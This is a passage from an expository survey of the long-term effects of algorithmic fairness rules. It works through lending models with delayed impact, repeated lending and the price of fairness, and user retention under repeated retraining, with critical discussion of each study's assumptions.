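Liu and colleagues prove general versions of these results. Their main assumption is that any loan that is profitable in expectation also raises the borrower's expected score. In the linear model, this means $u_-/u_+ < c_-/c_+$, which holds in the example because −4 is less than −2. A profit-maximising bank then makes only loans that raise expected scores, so it cannot lower a group's mean score.

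The assumption is reasonable for an ordinary bank, which loses the sum it lent if the borrower defaults but earns only interest if the borrower repays. It is less reasonable for a lender that charges very high fees or can seize valuable collateral. If a default costs the lender only half of what a repaid loan earns, every applicant in the example is profitable, so the lender approves all of them and A's mean score falls by 19.5 points, even with no fairness rule. The finding that profit maximisation does no active harm therefore depends on the assumed costs and doesn't carry over to every lender.

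Under the same assumption, the results for the two fairness rules are as follows.

- Either rule can do better for A than profit maximisation. For demographic parity, it is enough that the unconstrained bank lends to a smaller share of A than of B, that its rate in A is below the peak of A's outcome curve, and that A's share of the population falls within a certain range.
- Demographic parity does active harm if lending to A at B's profit-maximising rate would lower A's mean score and A is a small enough part of the population. In the example, "small enough" means under 25 per cent.
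- Equal opportunity can do active harm in the same way. The cut-off in the example is about 20 per cent.
- Equal opportunity is the safer of the two if the groups' score distributions have the same shape, with A's shifted downwards, if $\rho$ is linear in the score, and if lending to everyone in A with an above-average score would raise A's mean. Then it avoids active harm wherever demographic parity does, and in some further cases too.
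- Demographic parity never lends to less of A than profit maximisation does, as long as the unconstrained bank lends to a smaller share of A than of B. Equal opportunity sometimes does.

Neither rule is always better than the other. Choosing between them requires knowing both groups' full score distributions, not just the difference in their average scores.

A softer rule can do better than either. Liu and colleagues also consider a bank that may lend to the two groups at different rates but pays a penalty in proportion to the gap. They find the same three kinds of outcome, and the bank's policy moves from profit maximisation towards the strict rule as the penalty grows. In the example, a moderate penalty leads the bank to lend to 30 per cent of A, and it still lends to 60 per cent of B. A gains 6.75 points, B loses nothing, and the bank's profit is 223, compared with 124 under strict parity.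 A large penalty leads to the same lending as the strict rule and causes the same harm.

### When the bank underestimates a group

So far we have assumed that the bank knows everyone's true chance of repaying. Liu and colleagues show that if the bank underestimates A's scores, it lends to fewer members of A under both profit maximisation and demographic parity, and also under equal opportunity if the errors meet a further condition. Fairness rules can then help in more cases.

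Profit maximisation, the unconstrained policy, helps group A less when the bank underestimates A's applicants. Suppose the bank wrongly places half of A's best applicants in the 0.7 category. Profit maximisation then raises A's mean score by only 2.6 points, while equal opportunity still raises it by 6.75. Relative harm now begins at a lending rate of 41 per cent, up from 34 per cent.

The other reason is that a bank that underestimates A's chances of repaying will lend less under a rule that would otherwise make it lend too much. In every 100 members of A, 70 have a 0.5 chance of repaying. Suppose the bank instead believes that 60 of those 70 have only a 0.3 chance. It then expects demographic parity to cost more, and lends to only 40 per cent of each group. A's mean score rises by 3 points, whereas an accurate bank would have lowered it by 4.5. This supports using fairness rules where credit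 scores are known to be biased against a group. It is hardly a reason to leave the scores uncorrected, since the benefit depends on two errors happening to offset each other.

A fairness rule can also do harm more slowly, by affecting the accuracy of the bank's model. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) describes management science research in which parity requirements weaken a firm's incentive to invest in accurate models, which leaves everyone worse off, including the protected group. Liu and colleagues' model treats the bank's accuracy as fixed, so this effect would add to the one they describe.

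### The experiment with American credit scores

Liu and colleagues tested whether harm occurs with realistic score distributions, using 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk scores from 2003, which range from 300 to 850. The data include the distribution of scores among Black and non-Hispanic white Americans and the share of people at each score who defaulted, meaning they fell at least 90 days behind on some account over the next 18 to 24 months. In the simulated population, 18 per cent of people were Black and 82 per cent were white. As in the worked example, repaying a loan raised a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowered it by 150.

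When the bank lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the mean score of the Black group. Equal opportunity and profit maximisation did not, and they produced similar changes. When the bank lost ten times as much, none of the rules lowered the group's mean score. A bank facing losses that high lends only to people who are more than 91 per cent likely to repay, so it turns away many applicants who would gain from a loan. A fairness rule can therefore increase its lending by more before it starts lending to people a loan would hurt.

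The credit scores and default rates in this experiment are real, but the lending policies are simulated, and Liu and colleagues assumed the score changes of 75 points up or 150 down. The experiment shows that harm does not require an unusual population, but it is not evidence that any actual parity rule has lowered anyone's credit score.

### What happens to people who are refused

The assumption that counts most against demographic parity is that a refusal leaves an applicant's credit score unchanged. Liu and colleagues defend it by arguing that a denied application lowers a score only slightly compared with a default. They add that wrongful refusals still appear in the model as a growing gap between the groups. Later work often keeps the assumption. In the lending simulation of *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), an applicant's score rises one class after repayment, falls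 one class after a default, and stays the same after a refusal.

In the worked example, the conclusion changes if each refusal lowers a person's score by a fairly modest amount. If a refusal takes off more than 19.5 points, demographic parity is better for A than profit maximisation. Above 37.5 points, it is the best of the three rules because it refuses the fewest people. At 50 points, A's mean score falls by 24.5 under demographic parity, 28.25 under equal opportunity and 39.75 under profit maximisation. Liu and colleagues show that their results still hold when refusals lower scores, as long as profit maximisation does not lower the group's mean score and people with higher scores still gain more from a loan relative to a refusal. In the example, the first condition fails once a refusal takes off more than about six points.

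Valdrighi and colleagues use fifty points in their own simulations with the same credit data. That figure is as much an assumption as Liu and colleagues' zero. Zero is probably closer if "score" means the number at a credit bureau. But if it stands for a person's financial prospects, a refusal that keeps someone from training for a job or starting a business could greatly reduce those prospects.

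Valdrighi and colleagues also compare two fairness measures. The first is the gap between the groups' refusal rates, which a bank can shrink by refusing more white applicants. The second is the refusal rate of the worse-off group, which a bank can reduce only by lending more. Under the first measure, the cut-off for white applicants rose from about 600 to 700 as the weight on fairness approached 0.4, and the bank did best after deployment with no weight on fairness. Under the second, the cut-off for white applicants hardly moved, and the bank did better with some weight on fairness than with none.

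The more repayment raised a score, the more weight was worthwhile. When repayment added 37.5 points, for any weight below about 0.09, some higher weight would have made the bank or the applicants better off without making either worse off. This threshold was about 0.19 for a gain of 75 points and 0.27 for a gain of 150. At these three weights, the cut-off for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 620, 580 and 550 respectively.

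These results are consistent with the harm that Liu and colleagues found, because a bank can lower its refusal rate and become more successful while applicants' scores fall. Valdrighi and colleagues show this in an extreme case where a default lowers an applicant's score by 150 points, while repayment and refusal leave it unchanged. As the bank lent to more Black applicants, their average chance of repaying fell. A bank whose success was measured by accuracy still appeared to improve, because people who had defaulted were now easy to refuse correctly, but a bank measured only by the profits and losses on its loans showed no such gain.

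### One round, one score and one average

Liu and colleagues model only one round of lending. They argue that designers usually know when they will next review a system, and that over longer periods the wider economy may matter more than lending decisions. Their model leaves out borrowers who return with better scores and become profitable, a possibility that models with many rounds include. Loans that lower a group's mean score this year might benefit the group later, or the harm might accumulate, and a single round isn't enough to tell which.

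The theory also assumes that people with the same score are equally likely to repay, whichever group they belong to. This does not hold in the credit data, so the experiment lets the repayment curve differ by race. Liu and colleagues suggest that the curves may differ because the scores mismeasure the two groups differently. If so, adjusting the scores could restore a common curve, provided someone knows the right adjustment. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* reports that almost half of the Black individuals in its version of the data are in the two lowest score classes, and suggests that social factors the score does not fully capture may be responsible. If the repayment curves differ, even a bank that cared only about profit would want a different cut-off for each group, and such cut-offs may face legal challenges.

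A group's mean score does not show which members gain and which lose. In the worked example, demographic parity does active harm to A, but it produces 38 successful borrowers per 100 members, more than four times as many as profit maximisation does. It also produces 22 defaults, and the mean falls because each default counts twice as much as a repayment. Choosing the constants $c_+$ and $c_-$ settles, without discussion, the ethical question of how to weigh one person's new business against another's ruined credit. Liu and colleagues name variance and individual outcomes as subjects for future work.

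Schwöbel and Remmers (2022), in *The Long Arc of Fairness*, point out that the model's stated goal is the long-term well-being of disadvantaged groups, but it measures credit scores. They accept such stand-ins as unavoidable in formal work, but want designers to state the ethical goal separately so that others can challenge the choice of measure. They also think the function $\Delta(x)$ is hard to construct in practice. It would require data that follows people for years after a loan or a refusal, which machine learning researchers do not normally have.

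### Aiming at the outcome directly

A bank that knows $\Delta(x)$ has little reason to equalise lending rates and hope that A's scores rise. Liu and colleagues propose choosing the policy that raises A's mean score the most, subject to a limit on the profit the bank gives up. The solution is again a cut-off. The bank increases lending to A until it reaches the peak of the outcome curve or the profit limit, whichever comes first.

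In the worked example, A's gain peaks at 6.75 points, when the bank lends to 30 per cent of the group. This costs the bank 22 of its 245 units of profit, and B keeps all its loans. The gain matches the best result for A under equal opportunity, at less than a fifth of the cost. If the bank could give up only 11 units, it would stop at 20 per cent of A, and the gain would be 6 points. Schwöbel and Remmers welcome the proposal because it works backwards from the goal, whereas the usual approach picks a rule first and studies its consequences later. They expect it to suit public institutions better than companies, which tend to have shorter horizons and other priorities.

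The proposal is also more exposed to error than a parity rule. An auditor can check lending rates by counting loans, but checking that a bank has maximised A's expected score means trusting an estimate of $\Delta(x)$. If the bank makes that estimate, it has an interest in concluding that a loan would have hurt most of the applicants it refused.

### Learning the delayed impact from past decisions

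*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm, ELF (Enforcing Long-term Fairness), that doesn't require knowing $\Delta(x)$ in advance. ELF learns from records of an earlier model's decisions. Each record contains a person's features, group and true label, the earlier model's decision, and a later measure of how the person fared, such as their savings rate two years on. The user sets a minimum acceptable average of this measure for each group, for example the average under the earlier model, and a tolerated probability of failure $\delta$.

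To estimate what would happen under a new model, ELF uses importance sampling, which reweights each observed outcome $I_i$ by how much more or less likely the new model is to make the decision $d_i$ that the old one made for a person with features $x_i$:

$$\hat{I}_i = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(x_i, d_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(x_i, d_i)}\, I_i.$$

Suppose the old model approved people with certain features 20 per cent of the time and the new one would approve them 60 per cent of the time. Each approved person's outcome then counts three times, and each refused person's outcome counts half, because the chance of refusal drops from 80 to 40 per cent. On average, the reweighted outcomes equal those the new model would produce.

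ELF splits the records in two. It uses one part to search for an accurate model that seems likely to meet the constraints. It tests that model on the other part by computing a cautious lower estimate of each group's average outcome, using either Student's t-test or Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any quantity with a known range. If every estimate reaches its required minimum, ELF returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". Weber and colleagues prove that the probability of returning a model that violates a given constraint is at most $\delta$. They also prove that, with enough data, ELF almost always finds an acceptable model if one exists that meets the constraints with some margin.

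The guarantee covers the whole procedure, and returning no model counts as a success. An algorithm that returned no model nine times out of ten and an unfair model the tenth time would still satisfy the guarantee at $\delta = 10$ per cent. The second theorem matters for this reason, but it holds only in the limit of unlimited data.

Several of the assumptions are hard for a bank to meet. The old model must have had some chance of making every decision that the new one might make. A bank with a strict cut-off score of 620 has no approved applicants below 620 to reweight, so it would need to have approved some applicants below the cut-off at random. The effect of a decision must not depend on which model made it, which rules out cases where a loan is worth less because many neighbours got one too. And the world must not have changed since the bank collected the data. Weber and colleagues acknowledge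 that this last condition is awkward, because measuring effects over ten years means learning from decisions that are ten years old.

They tested ELF on American records of young people in foster care, using a model that predicts from five features whether someone will have a full-time job after leaving. The constraints required that neither Black nor white youth fare worse on average than under the earlier model, and each was allowed up to a 10 per cent chance of failure. In the main experiment, every model that ELF returned over 500 trials met both constraints. The comparison methods enforced either no fairness rule or one such as demographic parity or equal opportunity, and always failed the constraint for Black youth, sometimes failing both.

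ELF needed more data than the other methods and was somewhat less accurate. It returned no model with fewer than 1,000 records, and returned one 91 per cent of the time with 4,096. At 1,000 records its accuracy was 83 per cent, compared with over 90 for the other methods, though the difference shrank as the data grew. When decisions had little influence on how people fared, their effect was harder to distinguish from noise, and ELF returned models less often.

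The foster-care records are real, but Weber and colleagues resampled the employment labels and invented the delayed impact. Each person's outcome was a weighted sum of the model's prediction and random noise whose average depended on race. In the main experiment the prediction had a weight of 0.9, so a positive prediction always improved the outcome. The constraint therefore amounted to making positive predictions at least as often for each race as the earlier model had. The other methods were not given this constraint, so their failure is not surprising. The experiment confirms that ELF can enforce a constraint without being given its formula. But it does not test the situation behind Liu and colleagues' lending result, where a positive decision can leave the person worse off.

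## Repeated lending: whether investing in the weaker group pays for itself

In the one-round lending model, a loan to someone with a 70 per cent chance of repaying cost the bank 0.5 and raised the borrower's expected score by 7.5 points, but the bank gained nothing from the higher score. If the borrower returns next year with a better score, the bank may recover its money, and a fairness rule that pushes it to make such loans may cost it little in the end. In *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, Jabbari and Wang (2026) extend the one-round model to many rounds to find out when this happens.

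Their fairness condition applies to scores, not lending rates. A policy is $\alpha$-fair if, once the bank has lent and the scores have changed, the two groups' mean scores differ by no more than $\alpha$:

$$|\mu'_A - \mu'_B| \le \alpha.$$

The bank may lend to the groups at any rates, as long as the groups' mean scores end up close enough. If A is again the group with the lower scores, meeting this condition usually requires investing in A.

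Jabbari and Wang sort applicants by what a loan is expected to do for each side.

| | Loan raises the expected score | Loan lowers the expected score |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank expects a profit** | Profitable and improving | Extractive |
| **Bank expects a loss** | Investment candidate | Unprofitable and degrading |

With the costs used earlier, the investment candidates are the applicants with a 67 to 80 per cent chance of repaying. No loan is extractive, because Jabbari and Wang still assume that every profitable loan also raises the borrower's expected score.

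### The price of fairness in one round

The price of fairness is the share of its profit that a bank gives up by following the rule, in the worst case:

$$\text{PoF} = \max_I \left(1 - \frac{\text{Fair-OPT}(I)}{\text{OPT}(I)}\right).$$

Here $I$ is an instance, meaning a particular population and set of costs, $\text{OPT}$ is the bank's highest possible profit, and $\text{Fair-OPT}$ is its highest possible profit under an $\alpha$-fair policy. Jabbari and Wang prove that in a single round the price can come arbitrarily close to 1 as $\alpha$ shrinks, even if the two groups are almost identical.

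Suppose A and B are equally large, and 99 out of every 100 people in each have a 0.5 chance of repaying. The hundredth person in B has a 0.9 chance. The hundredth in A, the investment candidate, has a 0.7 chance and a score 30 points lower, so A's mean score is 0.3 points below B's. A rule forbids the bank from letting this gap grow. Without the rule, the bank would lend only to the hundredth person in B, which would raise B's mean by 0.525 points. Lending to A's investment candidate as well would raise A's mean by only 0.075 points and lose as much money as the loan in B earns. The most profitable way to comply is therefore to lend to nobody, which leaves the bank with no profit.

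The result is correct, but it depends on a very strict limit. In this example, the price is zero if the bank may let the gap grow to 0.825 points on a scale that runs to several hundred. The smaller the share of people who differ between the groups, the smaller $\alpha$ has to be for the price to be high.

### How long the bank has to wait

Now suppose A's investment candidate comes back every round and, as an approximation that ignores chance, each loan adds exactly 7.5 points. After four loans the applicant is 30 points up, has a 0.9 chance of repaying, and is worth 0.5 per round to the bank. The bank loses 2 over the first four rounds, earns it back over the next four, and makes a profit from the ninth round on. A bank that plans only six rounds ahead would expect to lose 1, so it would refuse the applicant.

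Discounting has a similar effect. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the applicant is worth

$$-0.5\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3) + 0.5\,(\gamma^4+\gamma^5+\cdots),$$

which is positive only if $\gamma^4 > 1/2$, or $\gamma$ above about 0.84.

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Rounds until the bank has recovered its loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 10 |
| 0.90 | 12 |
| 0.85 | 20 |
| 0.84 or less | Never |

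The discount factor can also stand for the chance that the borrower stays. If one borrower in six leaves for a competitor after each round, the bank does not recover its loss on average, even if it values future profit as much as present profit.

Evidence from a UK lender suggests that lenders can overlook profitable applicants when they judge loans by short-run results. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) studied a high-cost lender that assigned first-time applicants to loan examiners by blind rotation. Because some examiners were more lenient, the researchers could estimate how profitable borderline applicants were. Borderline immigrant applicants brought in nearly four times as much long-run profit as native-born ones, a difference of £570, and older borderline applicants brought in £347 more than younger ones. The short-run default measure that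 the firm used to evaluate its examiners showed no sign of bias against either group. Dobbie and colleagues estimate that a decision rule based on predicted long-run profit would have earned the lender about 61 per cent more per borderline applicant and removed the bias.

This supports the claim about horizons better than the claim about investment. The lender's long-run profit includes all of a borrower's later payments, and a borrower can be a profitable repeat customer without their finances improving.

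### What the long-run guarantee assumes

Over many rounds, Jabbari and Wang's policy lends to everyone whose expected score would rise and stops lending to anyone who defaults. They prove that the price of fairness then falls to roughly the default rate of the riskiest people the bank lends to. It falls this far because a profit-maximising bank with a long enough horizon would make nearly the same loans without a fairness rule.

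Chance makes this harder to prove than the break-even example suggests, because a run of early defaults could push investment candidates out of reach before they become profitable. Jabbari and Wang therefore assume that each repaid loan cuts the borrower's chance of default to a third or less of its previous level. A 30 per cent chance would fall to 10 per cent, then 3.3, then 1.1, so most defaults would come early. About 60 per cent of borrowers who start at 30 per cent would never default and reach the top score.

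Losing the other 40 per cent would be too many for the theorem. It also requires that everyone worth lending to has a very low chance of default from the start, at most

$$\frac{\beta}{N\,x_{\max}},$$

where $x_{\max}$ is the top score, $N$ is a large constant, and $\beta$ measures how much of the stronger group's lead comes from people worth lending to. With scores up to 100, a $\beta$ of 10 and an $N$ of only 10, the limit is 1 per cent. An applicant that safe loses the bank money only if a default costs more than 99 times what a repaid loan earns. At the four-to-one ratio used in the earlier examples, the theorem would have no investment candidates to apply to.

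The theorem's further claim that the gap between the groups shrinks by at least $\beta/2$ does not hold as stated. The proof leaves out the scores of people who reach the top, which is harmless if both groups have the same share of them. Suppose instead that 80 per cent of B and 30 per cent of A are worth lending to and start at 60 points, while everyone else has 40 points and never gets a loan. The mean scores start at 56 for B and 46 for A. Once all the borrowers have reached 100, the means are 88 and 58, so the gap has tripled from 10 points to 30. A policy that makes individual borrowers better off can therefore leave their group further behind if too few of its members qualify for the first loan.

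A second theorem drops the assumptions about default rates, and under it the price is exactly zero. The bank makes many loans to each person before it updates their score, so good and bad luck average out. But the number of loans is unrealistic. If repayment adds 10 points and default subtracts 20, the formula requires nearly 700 loans per person per round over a horizon of 100 rounds. The theorem also assumes that a loan is expected to raise a person's score whatever their current score is, which, read literally, includes even the riskiest borrowers.

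### Simulations with a long horizon

The experiments are more encouraging than the proofs. Jabbari and Wang simulated a million people over 100 rounds and compared the investment policy with three others: one that maximised each round's profit, one that did so under a loose limit on the gap between group means, and one that forced the expected gap to zero every round. The investment policy reduced the gap and earned more than any of them. It did so even though the assumption that each repayment cuts the risk of default to a third did not hold in this simulation, where the chance of repaying rose linearly with the score.

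However, the experimental settings are uncertain. Jabbari and Wang write that every profitable loan in their experiments also raises the expected score, but their printed baseline values do not meet this condition: a default costs the bank 2 and lowers the borrower's score by 14 points, while a repayment earns the bank 2 and raises the score by 2 points. The two default penalties were probably swapped in print, because swapping them back satisfies the condition and also fits the description of a second, riskier setting.

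If so, an average member of the weaker group starts with a score of 70, and at first costs the bank 2.8 and gains 0.8 points per round. Ignoring chance, the bank starts to profit from this person in about the 18th round and recovers its losses in about the 34th. A simulation that stopped after 30 rounds could have made the investment look like a mistake. Almost everyone in both groups would also start above the score at which a loan helps, so the problem of unequal shares would not arise.

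In other simulations, fairness became cheaper over time but did not pay for itself. In *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023), an unfair policy that maximised short-term profit earned the most in total under every set of dynamics tested. The policy designed for long-term fairness also made money, but less. Policies that enforced fairness from round to round lost money overall.

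### When the fairer policy is better for both sides

Valdrighi and colleagues let each lending policy, with its own weight on fairness, change the population once. A fairer policy beats a less fair one if, when each is evaluated on the population it created, the fairer policy does at least as well on both the bank's loss and unfairness, and better on at least one. This requires the fairer policy's effect on the population to reduce the bank's loss by more than the extra loss the policy caused on the original data.

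The easiest place to see this is at the bank's break-even point. With a default four times as costly as a repaid loan is profitable, an applicant there has an 80 per cent chance of repaying, so the loan costs the bank nothing on average. If repayment raises that chance to 90 per cent, the borrower is worth 0.5 in the next round. If the borrower defaults, the bank refuses them next time and loses nothing more. Lending now is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, in the next round, and refusing is worth nothing. The general formula for this gain is

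$$c_{FP}\,(\alpha^+ - \bar c),$$

where $c_{FP}$ is the cost of a default, $\alpha^+$ is the chance of repaying after one repaid loan, and $\bar c$ is the break-even chance. The gain is positive whenever repayment makes people better borrowers. A bank that puts no weight on fairness, or very little, then does worse than it could have done with more.

This is enough under what Valdrighi and colleagues call Rawlsian fairness, after the philosopher John Rawls, which judges a policy by the refusal rate of the worse-off group. Giving this measure more weight never makes the bank refuse more people in either group. Egalitarian fairness, which is measured by the gap between the two groups' refusal rates, requires two more conditions. The bank must gain more from the weaker group than it loses by refusing good borrowers in the stronger one, and the weaker group must not overtake the stronger one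 and create a new gap. The first condition failed in the simulations with American credit scores, where 88 per cent of applicants were white and the bank lost more on them than it gained from the weaker group.

In these simulations, a default cost the bank five times what a repaid loan earned, so the bank broke even at an 83 per cent chance of repayment. If repayment added 37.5 points to a borrower's score and default took off 150, a loan raised the expected score only of people with more than an 80 per cent chance of repaying. That left only people between 80 and 83 per cent as candidates for investment, meaning loans that lose the bank money on average but raise the borrower's expected score. When repayment added 75 points, this range started at 67 per cent, and when it added 150, at 50 per cent. This fits the earlier finding that a larger reward for repaying makes it worthwhile to put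 more weight on fairness.

The comparison leaves out the first round, in which the fairer policy makes its less profitable loans. This hardly matters for a small change in the cut-off, because loans near the break-even point lose almost nothing. But in the most favourable setting, the cut-off for Black applicants fell by about 100 points, so the bank would take real losses that the comparison does not count. The population also changes only once in the model, so it is unclear whether the bank's advantage would last.

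### Gains that come from people getting worse

A bank that measures itself by accuracy counts refusing a good borrower as an error, so it can also gain from lending when a default makes a later refusal less likely to be an error. The applicant in the earlier example has an 80 per cent chance of repaying. If the bank refuses this person in both rounds, the second refusal adds 0.8 expected errors. If it lends and the person defaults, their chance of repaying might fall to 50 per cent, and refusing them next time would add only 0.5. One such applicant in five defaults, so this adds 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06, to the apparent benefit of lending. The bank would record that gain even if repaying a loan benefited no one. The apparent accuracy gains in Valdrighi and colleagues' extreme case arise in the same way.

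A fairness measure can have the same defect. Equal opportunity counts only refusals of people who would have repaid. If a refusal harms people's prospects more than a default does, the bank can improve its score by refusing more people, because they eventually stop qualifying and further refusals no longer count. Checking whether the policy is helping therefore requires tracking the qualification rate itself.

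### Helping the worst-off first

*Policy Design in Long-Run Welfare Dynamics* (Wu, Abebe and colleagues, 2025) models this choice for a public agency that can help $M$ out of $N$ people at a time. A person who gets help gains $f$ on average, and a person who doesn't loses $g$. Better-off people gain more from help and suffer smaller setbacks, so as welfare increases, $f$ rises from $f^-$ to $f^+$ and $g$ falls from $g^+$ to $g^-$. A Rawlsian policy helps whoever is worst off. A utilitarian policy, as the paper defines it, helps whoever would benefit most right now.

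If the agency has enough resources, average welfare grows in the long run at these rates:

$$\text{Rawlsian: } \frac{M}{N}f^+ - \frac{N-M}{N}g^- \qquad\qquad \text{Utilitarian: } \frac{M}{N}f^+ - \frac{N-M}{N}g^+.$$

The utilitarian policy ends up helping the same $M$ people repeatedly, while everyone else falls to the level where setbacks are largest. The Rawlsian policy raises everyone to the level where setbacks are smallest and help does the most good. Suppose the agency helps one person in ten, help raises a person's welfare by 10 to 20, and setbacks lower it by 0.5 to 1. Average welfare then grows by 1.55 per step under the Rawlsian policy and 1.1 under the utilitarian one.

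"Enough resources" means that $M f^- > (N-M)\,g^+$, so even when everyone is badly off, the help adds more than the setbacks take away. Wu and colleagues call this the survival condition. If resources are so scarce that no policy can save everyone, the ranking reverses, and it is better to concentrate help on a few people who can be saved. The ranking depends just as much on how setbacks vary with welfare. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, the policies performed equally well when setbacks were the same at every level of welfare, and the utilitarian ones did better when setbacks were larger for better-off people.

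Wu and colleagues also ran the model with starting incomes from an American household survey, condensed into 206 simulated individuals. The agency helped one of them at a time. The Rawlsian policies were behind for the first few hundred steps, then moved ahead and stayed there. The effects of help, however, were invented, and they have to be very large. Because only one person in 206 gets help at each step, the survival condition requires each intervention to be worth more than 205 times the largest average setback.

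A bank has weaker reasons than this agency to be patient, because the agency counts every gain in welfare as a success and the bank counts only the part it receives as profit.

### Loans that are profitable and harmful

All the results about lending become much weaker if some loans are extractive, meaning that they profit the lender but lower the borrower's score on average. The high-fee lender described earlier earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses only 0.5 on a default. It therefore expects to earn 0.25 from an applicant with a 50 per cent chance of repaying, while the applicant's score falls by 37.5 points on average. A longer horizon does not change the lender's decision, because refusing earns nothing and leaves the score unchanged. The lender does better by lending until the applicant is no longer profitable, and the repeated loans add to the harm. Jabbari and Wang's fairness condition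 might not prevent this, since it limits the gap between the groups and is satisfied if both decline together.

A loan with a high interest rate can still benefit the borrower. *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008) reports a field experiment with a South African lender that charged 200 per cent annual interest. A computer randomly selected some narrowly rejected first-time applicants for approval, and loan officers approved 53 per cent of them. Six to twelve months later, the selected applicants were more likely to have kept their jobs, had higher incomes and were less likely to have gone hungry, though they also reported more depression and stress. The extra loans appear to have been profitable, but less so than the lender's ordinary ones.

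The experiment also tested whether loans to borderline applicants raise their credit scores, as the case for investment assumes. After 15 to 27 months, more of the selected applicants had a credit score, but Karlan and Zinman found no effect on the score itself, so a bank that looked only at scores would have concluded that the loans achieved nothing.

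## Repeated retraining: users who leave and applicants who adapt

In the lending models, borrowers come back every round and their scores change by fixed amounts. Real people can also leave a service that works badly for them, and they can decide whether a qualification is worth pursuing. If a company retrains its model each round to do best on its present users or applicants, either choice can lead to a lasting unequal outcome, even if the groups began as equals.

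### Losing the users a model serves worst

Suppose a speech recogniser makes more mistakes with some accents. People with those accents use it less and supply fewer recordings, so the company trains the next version mostly on everyone else. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe this with one equation per group:

$$N_k(t+1) = N_k(t)\,\nu(R_k) + b_k.$$

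Here $N_k(t)$ is the number of users from group $k$ in round $t$, and $R_k$ is the group's average loss, which measures how badly the model does for them. The retention function $\nu$ gives the share of users who stay, which falls as the loss rises, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers to the group each round.

If the loss is the error rate, and the fraction of a group's users who leave each round equals that rate, the group settles at $b_k/R_k$ users. With 1,000 newcomers a round, a group with a 10 per cent error rate settles at 10,000 users, and a group with a 50 per cent error rate settles at 2,000. The company then has five times as much data about the first group, even though the same number of people from each group try the service.

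Ordinary training minimises the average loss over current users, so larger groups count for more. Hashimoto and colleagues show that this can destabilise a model that starts out fair. In their simplest example, the service outputs a single number, which one group wants to be −1 and the other wants to be +1. Each group's loss is the squared distance between the output and the number it wants, and a share $e^{-\text{loss}}$ of its users stay. If the groups are the same size, the best output is 0, which gives both groups a loss of 1 and keeps 37 per cent of each.

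Now suppose chance gives the +1 group a lead of 100 users. This moves the output slightly towards +1, so more of the +1 group stay and fewer of the other. The shift adds about 74 users to the lead of 37 that would remain if 37 per cent of both groups stayed, making the new lead about 110. At first, the lead grows by another 10 per cent each round. Eventually the output approaches +1, where the other group's loss is 4 and fewer than 2 per cent of its users stay each round.

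This instability is not inevitable. If the share who stay were $e^{-2 \times \text{loss}}$, a lead of 100 would shrink to about 68, because most users in each round would be newcomers, who arrive in equal numbers. The risk is greatest when users stay long enough for past imbalances to accumulate but are still more likely to leave when the service works poorly for them.

### Training for the worst-served users

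Hashimoto and colleagues propose distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), in which the company minimises the highest average loss over all populations that differ from the current one by at most a set amount, rather than the average loss on current users. The company doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, only a lower bound $\alpha_{\min}$ on the smallest group's share of users. If it allows differences of up to $(1/\alpha_{\min}-1)^2$, measured by the chi-square divergence, this worst-case loss is at least as high as any group's loss, so minimising it limits every group's loss.

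In practice, the company can minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\text{loss}-\eta,\,0)^2\right],$$

which ignores losses below a level $\eta$ and squares the excess above it. Compare a model that gives 80 users a loss of 0.1 and 20 users a loss of 0.6 with one that gives all 100 a loss of 0.25. Ordinary training prefers the first, because its average is 0.2. With $\eta = 0.2$, the first scores 0.032 and the second 0.0025, so robust training prefers the second.

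A low enough worst-case loss also keeps every group's share of users above $\alpha_{\min}$, which allows the protection to last. How low the loss must be depends on the retention function, and Hashimoto and colleagues admit that the condition is hard to verify in practice.

They tested the method in a simulation with two groups, each gaining 1,000 new users per round. One classifier could serve both groups well, but the best classifier for either group was 50 per cent accurate on the other. Under ordinary training, accuracy for the minority fell rapidly after about 300 rounds in most runs. Under robust training, it stayed at about 80 per cent, and it was 75 per cent even when the minority made up 1 per cent of users.

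In a second test, with human participants, Hashimoto and colleagues trained autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets, with different mixtures of African-American English and Standard American English. They asked 1,000 online workers to retype ten tweets in one of the dialects using one of the systems, then rate their satisfaction and say whether they would keep using the system. For the African-American English tweets, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share willing to continue from 70 to 85 per cent. Both measures fell slightly for the Standard American English tweets. According to the retention equation, a lasting rise from 70 to 85 per cent would double the number of long-run users.

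This is better evidence than a simulated population, but it doesn't measure actual retention. The researchers assigned each worker a dialect, which the worker did not necessarily speak. Workers could also say they would continue without having to do so, and Hashimoto and colleagues simulated all the later rounds from these answers.

Robust training also treats anyone with a high loss as a member of a neglected group, so it gives extra weight to mislabelled records and malicious users, which produce high losses too. Hashimoto and colleagues consider it unsuitable for loans or admissions, where the people with the highest losses may not belong to the groups that have historically faced discrimination.

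### Matching the fairness rule to the reason people leave

A company that knows its users' groups could impose a fairness rule instead. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) use the same retention equation in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* to study whether such rules keep both groups in the system. If people leave because of errors, three common rules can fail to do so: a shared cut-off, demographic parity and a version of equal opportunity.

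Each of these rules ties the two groups' cut-offs together but allows many possible pairs. The company picks the pair with the fewest errors overall, which favours the larger group. As that group's share grows, its cut-off moves closer to its ideal and the other group's moves further from its own. Once the groups' shares start to change, they therefore keep changing in the same direction.

Zhang, Tekin and colleagues warn that a group may disappear, but in their main model a steady flow of newcomers normally prevents this. If the same number of people arrive from each group every round, and 90 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other stay, the second group shrinks to 20 per cent of users and remains at that level.

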